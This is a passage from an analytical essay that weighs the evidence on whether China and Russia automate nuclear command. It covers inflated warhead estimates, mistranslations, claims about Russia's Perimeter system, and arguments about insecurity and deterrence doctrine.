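US government estimates leaked to the press put China's total production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes. Even 2.8 tonnes would supply fewer than 1,000 warheads.

The warhead numbers themselves had a poor source. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on China's nuclear weapons, traced them with his colleague Gregory Kulacki and described the search in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011):

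1. In 1986 the magazine *Navy International* published an American writer's breakdown of China's arsenal.
2. *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine, apparently copied the figures in 1995 with small changes.
3. A mathematics professor summarised that article on Usenet, an early internet discussion network, and mistakenly attributed its figures to a leaked Chinese military document.
4. An anonymous Usenet user added a list of supposed nuclear plants, which later circulated as part of an essay under a student's name.
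5. Chinese bloggers discussed the essay, and Karber's slides cited the bloggers.

A reader could have mistaken these for several Chinese sources that agreed, when all of them probably went back to one American article. Karber's revised slides didn't solve the problem. They labelled a total of 2,350 warheads as Chinese data from 1995, but Kulacki (2011) pointed out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the blog post cited in the slides attributed the number to *The Trend* in its first sentence.

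Karber reasonably asked why a country with about 300 warheads would need so many tunnels. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, answered that China feared an American attack enough to make such a project believable even for a small force. Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, also concluded that the tunnels protected a few hundred weapons. A small force needs hiding places more than a large one does, because it can lose fewer missiles and still retaliate.

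The study also misread a satellite image, identifying a valley near Kunming, in southern China, as a base for the DF-31, a large missile carried on a truck. Kristensen placed a picture of the truck on the image at the same scale and found that the roads and entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the site was probably an ammunition depot. This error is typical of satellite imagery, which shows that a structure exists much more reliably than it shows what the structure is for.

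China's new silos could mislead in the same way as the tunnels, because the number of silos doesn't show how many missiles or warheads China has. Fifteen years after the Georgetown study, China's arsenal has grown but is still only about a fifth of the study's figure of 3,000 warheads, so the expansion doesn't vindicate the study.

### Proposals and translations

Readers most often misinterpret military journals by mistaking a proposal, or a remark about nuclear states in general, for a description of equipment in service. Yuan's sentence about expert systems and deep learning could be misread this way.

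In 2021 experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote that it was "necessary" to support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces with AI, as a tool for analysing the political and military situation. They would leave the final decision to officials. Zatsepina quotes the passage, which she takes from Shakirov's survey. It is the clearest Russian call for a nuclear decision aid described so far, and good evidence that some people in the ministry want one. But because the experts were making a recommendation, the passage isn't evidence that Russia has such an aid.

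Translation can change a claim even more. For example, a Russian report might say that "the missile forces have received a new *avtomatizirovannaya* combat control system". With the correct translation, "automated", the sentence means that machines carry an order after a person has given it, which is the second of the four levels of automation. With "automatic", it seems to mean that the equipment takes the decisive step itself. A reader who assumes that this step is the launch will think that Russia has reached the fourth level.

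Interfax made this substitution in a 2015 report. Karakayev's statement would make no sense with the same mistake, because it depends entirely on the difference between the two words.

Readers can also draw a false conclusion by combining separate reports. According to an American research paper quoted by Defense One, the Russian ministry expects a future automated control system to find targets and assign missile strikes "without human intervention". The passage is about networks for conventional weapons. Someone who read it alongside Interfax's report on the missile forces' "automatic" system could easily conclude that Russia plans to let machines order nuclear strikes, but neither article reports such a plan.

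### Anonymous officials and a Perimeter developer

Anonymous officials often stand to gain from what they say, and their anonymity makes it hard to judge how much they know. Ukrainian officials defending an attack on Russia's warning radars made a claim about the radars that Acton found mostly implausible. He could test the claim only because it concerned geometry.

Claims about Perimeter are much harder to test. In September 2026 the Dossier Center, Danwatch and The Sunday Times published documents about a vast command bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Khodorkovsky (2026) reports in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that, according to one of Perimeter's developers, modernisation had made it possible to retaliate without a final human decision once the system was switched to the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who founded the Dossier Center, is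 an exiled opponent of Putin, so he isn't a neutral source.

If the developer is right, Perimeter can operate at the fourth level (launch without a human decision), although people must still activate it. That would go beyond Yarynich's account, in which a crew in a bunker made the last decision. But the developer's claim is about what the equipment can do, not how Russia has set it.

Podvig (*Is the Dead Hand back?*, 2026) confirmed that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade of the bunker. He rejected headlines about a "reactivated" system, because Russia had never switched it off, and saw nothing to suggest that the basic principles of Russian command had changed. Podvig is the better source on the bunker, though a developer could know things about the software that he doesn't.

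*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares earlier interviews with former Soviet officials, who also disagreed. Some said the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed such a system but never put it into service, while others said it was active. The two groups may have been talking about different versions, one fully automatic and one with a crew. The developer's statement could involve a similar confusion, for example between a mode that engineers built and one that the military accepted for use. That statement is the strongest public evidence for a Russian system at the fourth level, but one person's account is not enough to establish that one is in service.

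### Two documents that don't seem to exist

A less reliable source, an anonymous web page about AI in nuclear command, argues that Russia has probably added machine learning to Perimeter. It relies partly on a 2021 national AI strategy, which supposedly required the arms industry to put AI into strategic deterrence systems, and on a 2023 update of Russia's military doctrine.

Neither document seems to exist. Russia adopted its AI strategy in 2019 and a longer version in February 2024. Zatsepina discusses the 2010 and 2014 versions of its military doctrine and the 2020 and 2024 versions of its nuclear deterrence policy. The supposed 2023 update may be a garbled reference to the November 2024 policy, which did widen the conditions for nuclear use. The 2021 strategy has no equally obvious explanation.

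The page has other errors. It names a deputy prime minister as the official who confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, but that was Karakayev. It also wrongly lists six minutes as the shortest flight time for an intercontinental missile between the United States and Russia. Many other details are correct, including the five missiles in Petrov's false alarm, so a reader who checked only those might trust the rest.

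### Does an insecure state automate more?

When direct evidence is missing, analysts often reason from incentives. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more likely to accept risky automation if they doubt their second-strike capability. A nuclear force must be able to launch whenever its leaders order it to, and must never launch otherwise. Automation can make retaliation more certain but can also make an accidental launch more likely. A state that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in an attack may accept that risk in return for more certain retaliation, which would be of little benefit to a state confident of surviving.

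Russia fits the argument only if insecurity includes fear for the command system. Perimeter entered service when the Soviet Union had a huge arsenal, so a shortage of missiles can't explain it. But Soviet leaders could lose their ability to order a launch within a few minutes. The paper that Defense One quoted makes a similar point about the present, describing autonomy and AI as ways for Russia to keep a reliable second strike and make its deterrent more credible.

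China is a harder test of the argument. For about 50 years its small force and lack of a full warning system should have given it reason to automate, but it kept its warheads in storage and planned to wait before retaliating. China lacked the technology for much of that time, but its leaders also seem to have cared more about preventing an unauthorised launch. It is now building a fast warning system and missiles that are ready to launch, even as its arsenal grows. The argument can explain this if American weapons have made China's leaders feel less secure despite having more warheads, as Zhang believes. But a theory that depends on how secure leaders feel is difficult to disprove, because outsiders often infer that feeling from the weapons the leaders build.

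Horowitz and colleagues also mention the Chinese concern with missed attacks, which supports their argument, but they cite the work of one researcher, Lora Saalman, published in 2018. Her work predates most of China's new warning satellites, and a country that trusts its sensors more may weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently.

Even if the argument is right, it is weak evidence about any one country. If one nuclear state in 20 would let a machine launch its missiles, and insecurity doubled that chance, nine in ten insecure states would still not allow it. Insecurity also does not explain the lower levels of automation, since the United States automated its warning and the sending of orders while having a very secure force.

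Another possible incentive is that automation makes nuclear threats more believable, because a machine programmed to launch won't back down as a leader might. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this in three experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Explicit nuclear threats worked better than vague ones. All three experiments also gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than ordinary ones, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. They made the case again in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

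The experiments measured how the target of a threat might react, not what leaders in Moscow or Beijing want. The incentive also works only if the other side knows about the machine, yet both governments say that people will keep control. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the Americans. Former officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues say it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain anyway. Insecurity therefore explains Perimeter better than the wish to make threats.

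### Different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina adds that states may use AI differently because they understand deterrence differently. In English, "deterrence" mainly means discouraging an attack with threats. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and Russian strategists use it to cover active steps taken before a war as well as threats. Russia's doctrine also combines nuclear and conventional weapons with efforts to influence what an opponent believes.

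Software can carry these assumptions into a crisis. If Russia sent mobile missiles out of their bases to restrain NATO, a Western decision aid whose designers expected deterrence to consist of threats might classify the move as preparation for an attack and recommend higher readiness. A Russian program could then classify NATO's higher readiness as a sign of hostile plans. Both programs would be working as designed, and Zatsepina worries more about this kind of escalation than about technical failure.

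A Soviet program called VRYAN shows that the general danger is older than modern AI. The KGB developed it to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then strengthened those fears. The leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers too much. This supports the view that assumptions can matter more than the technology. But biased data were also to blame, so the case only partly supports the argument about different ideas of deterrence.

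Zatsepina does not claim that Russia already uses AI in nuclear decisions, and the eight cases can't confirm her argument. Saltini also found that states' approaches to AI reflect their doctrines and military cultures, but the equipment visible from outside looks similar. Russia and China both combine satellites with large radars, and both say that people will make the decisions. Any difference would probably appear in the information a decision aid is designed to look for and the actions it recommends. One designed for China's no-first-use policy would have to establish whether an enemy had launched nuclear missiles. One based on the Russian idea of restraining an enemy might also recommend actions for Russia to take before any launch.
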